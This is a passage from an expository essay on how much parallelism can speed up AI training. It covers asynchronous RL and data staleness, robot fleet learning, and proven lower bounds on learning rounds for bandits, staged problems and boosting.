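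Straka and colleagues saved more time by reducing the number of sequential updates. Many moves come from positions where one side has already won, and the network learns almost nothing from them. Training on only the quarter of moves whose results differed most from expectation cut the gradient steps per round from 512 to 128. The agents learned about as much per round as before and completed twice as many rounds in a day. Three quarters of the sequential updates had therefore contributed little, so counting the steps in an ordinary run would have overstated how many were needed to learn the game.

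More simulators also help only if they provide different kinds of experience. Developers of robot-control systems often start thousands of simulated robots together and update the network every few steps. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) point out in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that every robot is then at the same stage of the task, so the network learns from a batch of beginnings, then a batch of middles, and can forget the beginnings before it sees them again. Starting the robots at different stages made training faster and let it benefit from more simulators. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot trained in much less time with 8,000 simulators than with the standard set-up, and ended with a higher reward.

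Even with a very fast simulator, the strategy-game agent could not start with the full game. A player wins by capturing the opponent's base, and an untrained network almost never finds a base that is 17 or more steps away. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six steps apart, then moved them further apart in stages, each time the agent could win 60% of its games against an opponent that played at random.

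The time an agent spent on the early stages also varied by chance. Five runs with the strictest filter differed only in their random starting values. Three improved quickly, but the other two stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours of a 24-hour test. To save time, a developer could start all five at once and keep whichever leaves the plateau first.

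## Learning from long tasks and physical robots

AlphaZero finished a chess game in about three seconds. Many useful tasks take hours, because a model has to write its answer one token at a time, wait for programs to finish running, or move physical objects. Running more copies of the model gives developers more episodes per day, but each episode takes as long as before.

Suppose every update needs complete episodes from the latest version of the model. Each version then has to start and finish an episode before the next version can exist, so

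serial time ≥ number of updates × length of an episode

A run of 1,000 updates on eight-hour tasks takes at least 8,000 hours, or 333 days. Running a million copies would give each update more data but would not shorten the run. The limit depends on how long the model takes to do the task, so if it does a person's eight-hour job in one hour, the limit falls to 42 days.

Real training runs can have far more than 1,000 updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 7,400 updates on a language model with 8 billion weights. The tasks in that run were short maths problems, but the table shows how long the same number of updates would take with longer tasks.

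| Length of an episode | 1,000 updates | 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 51 days |
| 2 hours | 83 days | 1.7 years |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 6.8 years |

If an update needs a whole batch of episodes, it has to wait for the slowest one. The conference slides for *AReaL*, a training system from Ant Group and several universities, give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. The whole batch takes two hours, and most of the chips sit idle while the longest answer finishes.

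### Updating the model while episodes run

The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which the system generates episodes and updates the model at the same time, as OpenAI Five did. Fu and colleagues report that their asynchronous system, AReaL, trained models on maths and coding problems up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems using the same number of chips, and that the final models were at least as good.

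The price is staleness, since the model has changed by the time an episode finishes. If developers accept data that is up to k updates old, they can fit k + 1 updates into the length of one episode, and the limit becomes

serial time ≥ number of updates × length of an episode / (k + 1)

With k = 8, the 1,000 updates on eight-hour tasks take at least 37 days instead of 333, and with k = 31 they take at least ten. How much the time can be shortened depends on how old the data can get before the model stops learning from it.

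*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the problem by updating the model in the middle of an answer. The system pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues from the same point, so the start of a long answer comes from an old version of the model and the end from a recent one. This assumes that the new version can sensibly continue what the old one began.

Piché and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 17,000 maths problems, using 128 chips. They compared the new method with a conventional system that generates a large set of answers, makes several updates from it and then generates the next set. The conventional system was stable with up to 32 updates per set, but training failed with 64. The new method reached the same scores about twice as fast as the 32-update version. Some of its training tokens were about 49 updates old, yet by a standard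 measure of mismatch its data was about as fresh as the conventional system's with eight updates per set. The speed comparison is partly an estimate, because they calculated how fast the conventional system would run on all 128 chips.

The maximum staleness in such a system, measured in updates, is roughly the time to generate an episode divided by the time per update. If an update takes one minute, the first tokens of an eight-hour episode will be 480 updates old when the episode ends, about ten times as stale as the oldest tokens in this experiment. Piché and colleagues also note that once hardware is plentiful, learning speed depends on how quickly the model can generate tokens and the environment can respond.

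### How much staleness is too much

Studies of language models report different results on how much staleness does harm. Khatri and colleagues let training run up to eight updates ahead of generation and found this the best setting they tried. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that allowing older data slowed learning over the first 400 updates, and that a limit of eight updates was the worst they tried. These results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues compared settings by number of updates, whereas Khatri and colleagues compared them by amount of computation. A system that learns less from each update can still learn faster overall if its chips are never idle.

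The size of each update, or learning rate, matters too. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small language models on maths problems and refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the answers only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. If the learning rate was too high, the model's scores collapsed, sometimes after improving for a while. The table gives the results for a model with 3 billion weights.

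| Updates between refreshes | Highest stable learning rate tested | Lowest learning rate that collapsed | Updates × highest stable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column roughly measures how far the model can move before it needs fresh data. This distance hardly grows as the number of updates rises, so tolerating staleness saves little time. If a model has to move a certain distance to learn a skill, and can safely move only so far per episode length, then the minimum number of episode lengths is fixed. Developers can divide the distance into more updates, but each update has to be smaller.

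However, that ceiling seems to depend heavily on the training method. The conventional system in the PipelineRL experiment was stable with 32 updates per set at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a product about 12 times the largest stable one in the table. Piché and colleagues corrected for staleness by giving less weight to text that the current model had become less likely to write, while Song and colleagues deliberately added no such correction. The two experiments also used different models and data, so the correction may account for only part of the gap. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes limiting each update more tightly as the data gets older, which may prevent a collapse but also restricts how much the model can learn from an old episode.

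Some staleness is avoidable. Li and colleagues distinguish updates that happen while an episode is running from those that happen while the finished episode waits in a queue. Their system discards some finished episodes when the queue gets too long. On maths problems, it matched the accuracy of training that waits for every episode, using 47% less chip time. Discarding queued episodes would help little with an eight-hour task if nearly all of the staleness builds up while the episode runs.

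Discarding the oldest episodes also changes what the model learns. *DORA* (2026) finds that answers one update old were 47% longer at the median than fresh ones. They were also correct slightly less often (55.6% against 58.9%), but this difference disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The answers were older because hard problems take longer. A strict age limit would therefore remove mainly hard problems, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that time limits can bias training towards short responses. Developers could instead make the trainer wait for slow episodes, but *LoongSage* (2026) points out that the slowest tasks then hold up everything behind them.

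### Making the episodes shorter

Developers can also try to have a system learn from a long task before the task is over. OpenAI Five learned from its half-minute segments of play, helped by the game's frequent rewards. Some systems for language models also split long answers into parts, so that no update has to wait for the longest one. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes one such system and reports that its stale data had a negligible effect once corrected for. But splitting an answer doesn't show whether its first part was good, so if the only score comes at the end, training on that answer still has to wait for it.

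An intermediate reward scores an agent before it finishes the task. A coding agent could receive one each hour for the number of tests its program passes. If the hourly scores are enough to learn from, the minimum time for 1,000 updates falls from 333 days to 42. The method assumes that progress after one hour predicts success after eight. An agent that spends its first three hours on a sound design might pass fewer tests in that time than one that writes a quick program it later has to throw away, and training on hourly scores would favour the quick program.

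Developers can also replace the long task with a shorter one. Half-hour tasks would reduce the minimum to 21 days if they teach the same skills. Some skills, such as remembering why one rejected an idea five hours ago, may appear only in long tasks. To allow for this, developers can start with short tasks and finish with long ones.

| Plan for 1,000 updates | What it assumes | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
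| Wait for complete eight-hour episodes | Nothing further | 333 days |
| Accept data up to eight updates old | Slightly old data still teaches the right lesson | 37 days |
| Score the work every hour | Hourly scores predict the final result | 42 days |
| Use half-hour tasks instead | Skill at short tasks carries over completely | 21 days |
| 900 updates on half-hour tasks, then 100 on eight-hour tasks | Most of the skill carries over | 52 days |

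Developers can combine these methods. With hourly scores and data up to eight updates old, the minimum is under five days. Their errors may also combine, because an update would then rely on an early guess about work by an outdated model.

Khatri and colleagues provide some evidence that training settings chosen on short episodes also work on longer ones. They chose their settings with answers limited to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and their method still predicted how performance would grow when they raised the limit to about 33,000. Developers can therefore do much of their experimenting on shorter episodes. However, this evidence is about the training method and doesn't show that a model trained on half-hour tasks can do eight-hour ones. The increase was also less than threefold, compared with sixteenfold in the mixed plan. Finally, their system forced the model to stop reasoning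 and answer when it reached the limit, so it kept episodes short by giving up on tasks that need more time.

### Robots that learn together

Folding a shirt takes a robot time, but a company can gather experience faster by having a hundred robots fold shirts at once. Google's QT-Opt project was an early example of robots learning in parallel. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the project trained a shared grasping system on data from real robots and updated it while the robots kept working.

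*SOP* (2026) measures how much time extra robots save. Its two-armed robots started with a model already trained on about 160 hours of demonstrations. They practised restocking grocery shelves while a person stood by to take over when a robot was about to fail. A central computer trained the shared model on the results and sent new versions back to the robots.

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-hours used by then | Success after three hours |
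|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

Four robots reached the same level 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more total robot time. *SOP* calls this speedup approximately linear, which seems generous. Going from two robots to four saved proportionally more time than going from one to two, so there is no sign of a ceiling yet, but three fleet sizes are too few to predict what a hundred robots would do.

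The same experiments suggest why robots can't collect all their data in advance. Starting from a weaker model, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised success only from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Even if four robots practised throughout, that is only 12 robot-hours. Experts rarely make the robot's particular mistakes, so their demonstrations rarely show how to correct them. The robot has to practise before anyone knows which mistakes need correcting, and it starts to make different ones as it improves.

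*Learning from Fleet Experience* used a much larger fleet of 96 robots, which collected 660 robot-hours of experience in 9,834 episodes in one working day. One robot running day and night would have needed almost four weeks to collect as much. One of the tasks, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, takes two to three minutes.

When a robot failed, the training program searched successful episodes, including those of other robots, for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. It then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done. Operators reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt had worked, but they no longer showed the robots what to do.

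| Robots in training | Failures in 120 tests of phone packing |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 96 | 2 |

Each robot collected data for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so the larger fleet collected six times as much data. The results therefore show how much better a model can get in a fixed time, not how much sooner it reaches a given level. Sixteen robots would need over 40 hours to collect what 96 collected in that day. If the smaller fleet then did equally well, the larger one would have saved five sixths of the time, but the experiment did not test this.

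More robots did not always help. Training with a fleet of eight left the model worse at packing phones than it was at the start, possibly because the fleet produced too few kinds of success to learn from. With sixteen robots, the success rate rose from 79% to 87% when the program searched for successful episodes that addressed the model's current weaknesses, but fell to 64% when it trained on all successful episodes equally.

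The method needs successes to copy, so it can't start with a robot that always fails. The developers first trained their models on human demonstrations and then on human corrections. Across five tasks, the corrections raised average success from 36% to 81%, and the robots' own experience then raised it to 97%. These three stages had to happen in order, however large the fleet was.

In both projects, each robot picked up new versions of the model while it worked, rather than in fixed rounds of collecting data and retraining. In the 96-robot run, each robot completed about 100 episodes on average, so it had at most about 100 chances to try out an improved model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also tested a rival method that retrained only once, using data from many robots and further human corrections. That method succeeded at phone packing 75% of the time, against 98% for the continuous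 method. Because the two methods also differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra retraining contributed.

The robots would have collected only 33% as many episodes if they had waited for each other. The developers calculated this from the recorded times of the 96-robot run, assuming that every update required one new episode from every robot. Breakdowns explain a small part of the loss. Most of it comes from differences in the length of episodes and of the pauses between them, since with 96 robots at least one is nearly always slow.

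### Collecting demonstrations in advance

People can record demonstrations in parallel without waiting for a robot to improve. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports training on about 20,000 hours of real-world manipulation from nine types of robot, and finds that performance kept improving with more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses over 100,000 hours, much of it recorded with handheld grippers. One person recording around the clock would need more than eleven years to produce that much, but a thousand people could do it in about 100 hours each.

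These robot models learn from the tens of thousands of hours of physical experience that Byrnes discussed, but they don't need to go through those hours in sequence. They are very different from the system he imagined, and they learn mainly from movements that people chose. The *SOP* results suggest that such data gives a robot a good start but that the last part of training still needs practice.

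### What simulation can replace

A simulator shortens each episode. If it runs 100 times as fast as the real world, an eight-hour episode takes just under five minutes, and 1,000 updates that each wait for fresh episodes take 3.3 days instead of 333. Developers can also run more simulators without buying robots, and save time between attempts. *SOP* notes that resetting a simulated environment is trivial, whereas a fleet of real robots needs staff to do it.

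Simulations do not always run faster than real time. OpenAI ran Dota at half speed, and a realistic simulation of cloth or of a person's behaviour may need so much computation that it also runs slower than real time. Each moment in a simulated episode depends on the one before, so extra chips can speed up the episode only as far as they can share the calculations for a single moment.

A simulator also does not change the order in which a system must learn, because each update still builds on the one before. A system too weak to reach useful situations in reality will usually fail to reach them in the simulator too. Developers can make these situations easier to reach by starting episodes halfway through a task or by simplifying the task, as Straka and colleagues did in their strategy game. Theorists have proved that, for some problems, every method needs many rounds of data collection, even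 if each round is instantaneous.

Simulators also contain only what their makers know how to model. A coding agent can run its program on a computer, but nobody can simulate exactly how customers will use that program next month. If a simulator gets something wrong, a system trained in it may learn to rely on the error, so developers have to test the system in the real world and perhaps correct it there. If they need ten rounds of correction on the real eight-hour task after the 3.3 days of simulated training, those rounds will take at least another 3.3 days. Then 1% of the updates would account for at least half of the total time.

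## Learning problems proved to need many rounds

For a few kinds of learning problem, theorists have proved the minimum number of rounds any method needs, however short each round is. A round is a period in which learners gather data without hearing from each other. When it ends, they pool their results and make new plans.

### Finding the best of many options

Suppose a company has 10,000 designs for a web page and wants the one that visitors click on most. Each visitor sees one design and either clicks or doesn't, so it takes many visitors to tell two good designs apart. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts.

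In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013), Hillel, Koren and colleagues asked how much faster k learners can find the best option than one learner can. Each learner tries one option at a time and can react to its own results. If the learners share every result immediately, they can imitate a single learner and finish k times as fast, but if they never communicate, they finish no faster than one learner would.

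The work depends on how close the other options come to the best one. If option i is worse by Δᵢ, a lone learner needs roughly

work ≈ 1/Δ₂² + 1/Δ₃² + … + 1/Δₙ²

trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. An option that is worse by ten percentage points adds about 100 trials, and one that is worse by a single point adds about 10,000.

Hillel and colleagues concentrated on learners that report only once, at the end. A plain majority vote doesn't help them, because each learner would first have to solve the whole problem alone. Dividing the options among the learners can also fail, because if the two best options are nearly equally good and go to the same learner, that learner has to do most of the work.

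The solution combines the two ideas. Each of the k learners draws a random sample of 6n/√k of the n options, so 10,000 learners would each take 6% of them. Each learner spends half its trials looking for the best option in its sample and the other half measuring that option's average reward. Most samples leave out the best option overall, but a learner whose sample includes it has a much smaller problem to solve. At least 2√k learners can be expected to vote for the best option. The group then ignores every option with √k votes or fewer and picks the remaining option with the highest average reward.

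This makes k learners about √k times as fast as one, so 100 learners are about ten times as fast but use ten times as many trials in total. Hillel and colleagues also proved that no method with a single exchange at the end can do much better in general. In a problem like the one their proof uses, 9,998 of 10,000 options never pay, one pays 51% of the time and one pays 49%. A lone learner needs on the order of 10,000 trials to find the two that pay and another 10,000 to learn which of them pays more often.

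If 100 learners make only 100 trials each, each has about a 1% chance of finding the best option. About one learner finds it and can try it at most 100 times, far short of 10,000. With 1,000 trials each, about ten learners find it, and together they can try it up to 10,000 times. Cutting the time tenfold reduces both the number of learners that find the option and the number of times each can try it, which produces the square root.

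An extra exchange halfway through would solve this problem. The learners could divide up the options, report which two are good, and then all compare those two. They have to wait because nobody can choose the most useful trials until somebody has found the two good options.

Problems with many grades of quality take more exchanges. In each round of another method from the same paper, the learners try every remaining option equally often, pool the results, and drop the options that trail the leader by more than a set margin. The margin starts wide and halves each round. Finding an option within one percentage point of the best takes at most eight rounds, and within a tenth of a point at most eleven. The speedup is then the full factor of k, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

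Hillel and colleagues did not know whether a second exchange would improve on √k. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019) showed in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* that it does when the learners have a fixed time limit. With m exchanges, their method is about k^(m/(m+1)) times as fast as one learner, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Exchanges | Speedup with 100 learners | Speedup with 1 million learners |
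|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 22 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 46 | 100,000 |
| 13 | 72 | 373,000 |

They also proved that, with k learners, any method with close to the full speedup needs on the order of ln k / ln ln k rounds, while about ln k rounds are enough. For a million learners, ln k is about 14.

The lower limit comes from a problem in which about half the options are clearly bad, a quarter are somewhat better, an eighth better still, and so on. The learners don't have time to test every option precisely, so they have to discard the worst ones before they can examine the rest. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. With no rounds, a learner can only guess, and if no method can solve a smaller version of the problem in r − 1 rounds, none can solve a larger one in r rounds.

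If the learners must instead keep going until they are confident in the answer, the number of rounds depends on the gap between the two best options. Tao and colleagues point out that this can take more rounds, so it helps to know in advance how long the job should take.

These results are fairly encouraging for forecasts about AI copies. A million copies that report just once are only about as fast as a thousand that share everything. But if they pooled what they had learned every hour, as in the example based on Steinhardt's forecast, 13 exchanges would take a little over half a day.

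### Problems that come in stages

Some problems need far more rounds because a learner can't reach the later stages until it has learned the earlier ones. For example, a hospital might want to improve a treatment with several stages. If the first stage works badly, patients may refuse to continue, so the hospital learns little about the second.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of problem. It assumes that collecting data is easy but changing the policy, the rule for choosing actions, is slow. A new medical treatment, for example, has to pass safety tests before anyone can use it. In each round, or deployment, the learner chooses a policy and runs it unchanged for N episodes.

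A combination lock with 100 dials of ten digits each illustrates the difficulty. Each attempt goes through the dials in order and ends at the first wrong digit. One person needs about 450 attempts on average to open the lock. If a million people make one attempt each per round and compare notes between rounds, they can try every combination of the next six digits in each round. They therefore learn six digits per round and open the lock in 17 rounds, which is only about 26 times as fast as one person.

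Huang and colleagues proved a general limit of this sort. For a problem with H stages, described by d independent features, there are cases in which any method needs more than

(H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉)

rounds, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In the lock, H is 100 and d corresponds to the ten digits on each dial.

| Attempts per round | Digits learned per round | Rounds to open the lock | Minimum from the theorem |
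|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 17 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 13 |
| 1 million | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 trillion | 14 | 8 | 4 |

The theorem's minimum is lower than the number of rounds the lock takes because the proof's constants are loose. Raising the attempts per round from a million to 100 trillion, a factor of 100 million, only about halves the number of rounds in both columns.

The proof uses a family of problems much like the lock. In each stage, one situation leads onwards and the others are dead ends. One dead end has a slightly better chance of a final reward, and the learner has to find it. All other steps give the same reward, so the rewards don't help the learner find the path. If the learner doesn't know the path beyond some stage, a plan made in advance has about a one in d^L chance of getting L stages further. Once d^L is much larger than N, the data almost certainly contains nothing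 about the stages beyond that point, so the learner needs another round to continue from there.

The copies also have to act differently from one another, because a million copies that all act the same way would test only one possibility at a time. The limit above allows for policies that choose actions at random, so different episodes can try different actions. Huang and colleagues show that if every episode in a round must follow the same deterministic policy, the learner may need more than (d − 1)(H − 1)/2 rounds, or at least 446 in this example, even with unlimited data per round.

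A method that explores one stage per round can solve such problems in H rounds, where H is the number of stages. If some situations are hard to reach, it has to collect more data in each round. For 100 stages, the method uses 100 rounds, far more than the proven minimum of 7.

Earlier theoretical work found that problems with many stages need little more data in total than problems with one stage. Adding stages can therefore lengthen the longest chain of learning without adding much to the total work.

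Huang and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the rules are the same at every stage. Their example is the video game Breakout, in which a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Self-play, as in OpenAI Five, has a similar structure, because a network that can't beat weak opponents has no strong ones to practise against.

### Correcting earlier mistakes

Boosting combines many poor classifiers into a good one. A simple rule for spotting junk mail might be right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. A boosting program finds one such rule, gives more weight to the messages that rule got wrong, and looks for another rule that does well on the reweighted messages. After many rounds, the program classifies each message by taking a vote among the rules.

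AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, reweights the examples after each round. If a rule is right on 55% of the examples by weight, AdaBoost raises the weight of the examples the rule got wrong by a factor of 55/45, or 1.22, relative to the rest. The rule would now score exactly 50%, so the next one has to pick up something different. Popular boosting programs often take hundreds or thousands of rounds to reach their best accuracy.

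Theorists write the accuracy of the weak rules as 1/2 + γ, so γ is 0.05 in this example. AdaBoost needs on the order of ln m / γ² rounds, where m is the number of training examples. Here 1/γ² is 400, so boosting rules that are barely better than chance takes many rounds.

Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, asked whether more machines could shorten boosting. They let the boosting program call the weak learner, the program that finds the rules, many times in each round, each time with different weights on the examples. They proved that using far fewer than about 1/γ rounds requires exponentially many calls. The exponent depends on the VC dimension d, a standard measure of how varied the available rules are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

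The proof constructs an unhelpful weak learner. In each round it picks a random 90% of the examples whose labels are still hidden, then gives random answers for those and correct answers for the rest. On average it is right on all of the 10% and half of the 90%, which gives the promised 55% accuracy. The weak learner doesn't reveal which examples it picked, so asking more questions in the same round hardly helps the boosting program. After ten rounds, 35% of the labels are still hidden. Getting the error down to 1% by guessing the hidden labels takes about 37 rounds in total.

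Every round reveals a fixed share of the hidden labels, so this argument could only prove a minimum of about 1/γ rounds. Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024), in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting*, found a weak learner that reveals less per round. They treat each example as a coin that lands on the correct label 55% of the time. In each round the weak learner tosses every coin once and returns the results as its rule. It takes about 540 tosses to know with 99% confidence which side a coin favours, and this number grows as 1/γ².

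Making more calls in one round doesn't give the boosting program extra tosses, because the same rule is a good enough answer to almost all of those calls. If the program asks about only a few examples at a time, the weak learner answers with a different, randomly generated rule that happens to do well on those few. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a boosting program needs either about 1/γ² rounds or a number of calls exponential in d.

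They also found a way to use fewer rounds by making more calls, and *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) improved it. At the start of each round, the program draws many random samples of the examples and trains a rule on every sample at the same time. It then runs R steps of ordinary boosting, choosing each rule from the ones it already has. Testing an existing rule takes much less computation than training a new one. The method works as long as one of the rules still suits the new weights, but the weights move away from their starting point exponentially fast, so the number of samples has to grow exponentially with R.

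With p rounds and t calls per round, the trade-off is roughly

p × ln t ≈ d × ln m / γ²

and da Cunha and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible over most of the range. Halving the number of rounds therefore squares the number of calls per round. The table gives an idea of the cost for γ = 0.05 and d = 5. It sets the unknown constants to 1 and leaves out the dependence on m. The constants in the proof are larger, so the guaranteed cost is higher still.

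| Rounds | Calls to the weak learner in each round |
|---|---|
| 400 (ordinary boosting) | 1 |
| 200 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 490 million |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

At one extreme of the trade-off between rounds and calls, Karbasi and Larsen describe a method that finishes in a single round and is as accurate as AdaBoost, but the number of calls it needs grows exponentially with d × ln m / γ².

Of the three problems, boosting speeds up the least when run in parallel. A million machines could easily do the 22,000 calls and halve the time. But cutting the number of rounds to 100 would require each machine to do hundreds of calls per round, which would take longer than ordinary boosting.

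### Problems that are serial to solve

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, the source of the Sudoku example of wide and deep problems, makes a different claim that sounds similar. Liu and colleagues propose that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, need more sequential steps of computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough.

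A problem counts as parallel here if a network of reasonable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a problem of that size might take 20 or 400 steps instead of a million. If no such network exists, the problem is inherently serial. A fixed-depth network that produces its answer in one pass can't solve such problems in general, but a language model that writes out its reasoning can do better, because each token it writes adds a step.

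A standard example is a row of black and white cells that changes according to a fixed rule called Rule 110. Each new cell depends on three cells in the previous row, so the rule covers eight cases. No one knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the rows in order.

But Rule 110 is very easy to learn. A learner needs one example of each of the eight cases, in any order, and eight learners could collect them at the same time. The combination lock takes many rounds to learn, but once people know the combination, a hundred of them could set all the dials at once. Whether a task must be carried out step by step is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds it takes to learn.

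The two claims also differ in what they assume. No one has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time is inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some are, and Liu and colleagues assume it. The theorems about rounds don't need this assumption, because they concern missing information. Even an infinitely fast computer can't deduce the next digit of the lock from attempts that never reached it.

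Liu and colleagues do discuss learning in one place, where they note that many reinforcement-learning methods need an unbiased estimate of the reward a policy will earn, which generally requires playing an episode out step by step. Playing thousands of episodes at once makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't produce it any sooner. This limits how short a round can be but doesn't show how many rounds are needed.

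They also prove that some decisions are inherently serial, given the same assumption. In their example, an agent compares two logic circuits and earns more for choosing the one in which a signal travels further. No parallel method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible reward on every such problem. They note that a long serial computation could instead find a good policy, which could then be compressed into a fast one. The agent could then act quickly, but its training would still require the serial computation.

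The cited experiments mostly concern the use of trained models. On four sets of maths problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. If a model has to think for an hour to make a good attempt at a task, every round of practice takes at least an hour. Learning is therefore especially slow when a task needs both long thinking in each attempt and many successive rounds of practice.

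### How far the theorems apply to real training

The proved minimums are much smaller than the number of updates in real training runs. A million learners can find the best option in about 14 rounds and open the lock in 17. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training took at least 350,000 gradient steps, and OpenAI Five's took 7 million. The theorems show that some problems can't be solved in just one or two rounds, but they don't show that the steps in those training runs were necessary.

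They also describe the hardest cases, and how much having few rounds slows learning depends on the case. Hillel and colleagues note that if all the options may be almost equally good, trying each equally often is close to the best strategy. Learners can plan that in advance, so k of them get the full k-fold speedup with one exchange. Extra rounds matter when a lone learner could save a lot of work by reacting to early results, as it could with the 9,998 options that never give a reward.

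A minimum may also apply only to certain methods. In 2013 Long and Servedio proved that boosting needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds however many calls it makes. They assumed that the program weights each example using only that example's label and the earlier rules' answers. The newer methods also draw random samples, so the proof doesn't cover them, and they can use fewer rounds. Lyu and colleagues mention other researchers' experiments in which similar sampling methods worked well.

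Even the newer boosting theorems apply only to programs that learn through a weak learner and know nothing about the rules the weak learner chooses from. In the problem that Karbasi and Larsen construct, the correct rule is one of at most 2^d candidates (about a million when d = 20). A program with a list of the candidates could check them all against the training examples in one round, without calling the weak learner. The limits also don't apply to training a neural network directly, because that doesn't use a weak learner.

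Prior knowledge has an even larger effect in problems with stages. If somebody reveals the first 60 digits of the lock, a million people need seven rounds to find the other 40, and if all 100 are revealed, they need none. Prior knowledge also reduces the number of rounds in the problems from the proof by Huang and colleagues. With H = 100 and d = 10, a recording of one episode that follows the right path to the end leaves 891 dead ends to compare. The learner can test them all in a single round by dividing the episodes among them.

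Language models get this kind of help from their training text. A model that can't yet write the first page of a proof can still practise predicting the last line, because the text supplies everything before it. In the lock example, this would mean starting attempts at every dial with the earlier dials already set correctly. Ten attempts at each dial would then reveal the combination in one round. The model may still need many gradient steps to learn from the text, but it can practise on the later pages before it has mastered the early ones.

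Developers can sometimes get the same benefit without demonstrations. Huang and colleagues point out that fewer rounds may be enough if episodes start from a wide range of situations, or if every situation is reachable within a few steps. A simulator that can start from any saved position makes varied starts possible, provided developers already have a wide range of positions to load.

Even with demonstrations, a learner may still need rounds of practice to find and correct its own mistakes, as the shelf-stocking robots in *SOP* did. Huang and colleagues mention several methods that start from existing data and continue with practice, but note that none has a guarantee about the number of rounds.

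Demonstrations also exist only for things that somebody can already do. A system that learns chess from human games can skip the rounds in which people discovered the openings, but it can't learn from those games how to play better than any human. Similarly, an AI system developing a new treatment can read about every earlier trial in parallel. But if each new stage of the treatment depends on what happened to patients in the stage before, the system is in the same position as the people at the lock, and each round may take months.

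## The order in which neural networks acquire skills

A language model's training text contains simple sentences and difficult proofs from the start, so the model, unlike the people at the combination lock, doesn't have to wait for data. Even so, networks that receive all their data at once often learn one skill after another.

How much time parallel learning can save depends partly on why a network learns skills in a particular order. If it learns to count before it learns to multiply only because counting is more common in the data, developers could change the order by changing the data. But if it can't learn to multiply with a practical amount of compute until it can count, it must learn to count first, however many processors it uses.

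### Sparse parity and the Domino effect

Researchers often study this question with artificial tasks because they know exactly what parts each task has. In a popular one, sparse parity, the network receives a string of random bits, for example 64 zeros and ones, and has to decide whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions matter from examples with answers. Knowing only some of the positions doesn't help, because if four matter and the network looks at only three of them, odd and even remain equally likely. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen.

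Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained networks on several parity tasks at once and observed what they call the Domino effect, in which a network starts learning one task quickly just as it finishes learning another. In one experiment, one task was ten times as common in the data as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although its frequency might suggest ten times as long. The network made little progress on it until it had learned the common one.

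In another experiment, a small network received 32-bit strings and had to compute three parities for each: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and all four bits together. Every gradient step used all 10,000 training examples, so the network had the data for all three tasks throughout. Even so, it began to learn the four-bit parity only after it had mastered both two-bit parities.

### Frequency and dependence

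The two tasks in the frequency experiment are unrelated. Ziming Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the way some optimisers work. The clearest case is SignGD, which uses only the direction in which each weight should change and moves every weight by the same amount. The common task usually has the larger gradient, so it determines the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient shrinks to almost zero and the rare task determines the direction instead.

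With plain gradient descent, the tasks don't compete in this way, but the rare task has a small gradient, so a task that is ten times as rare takes roughly ten times as long to learn. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls in between.

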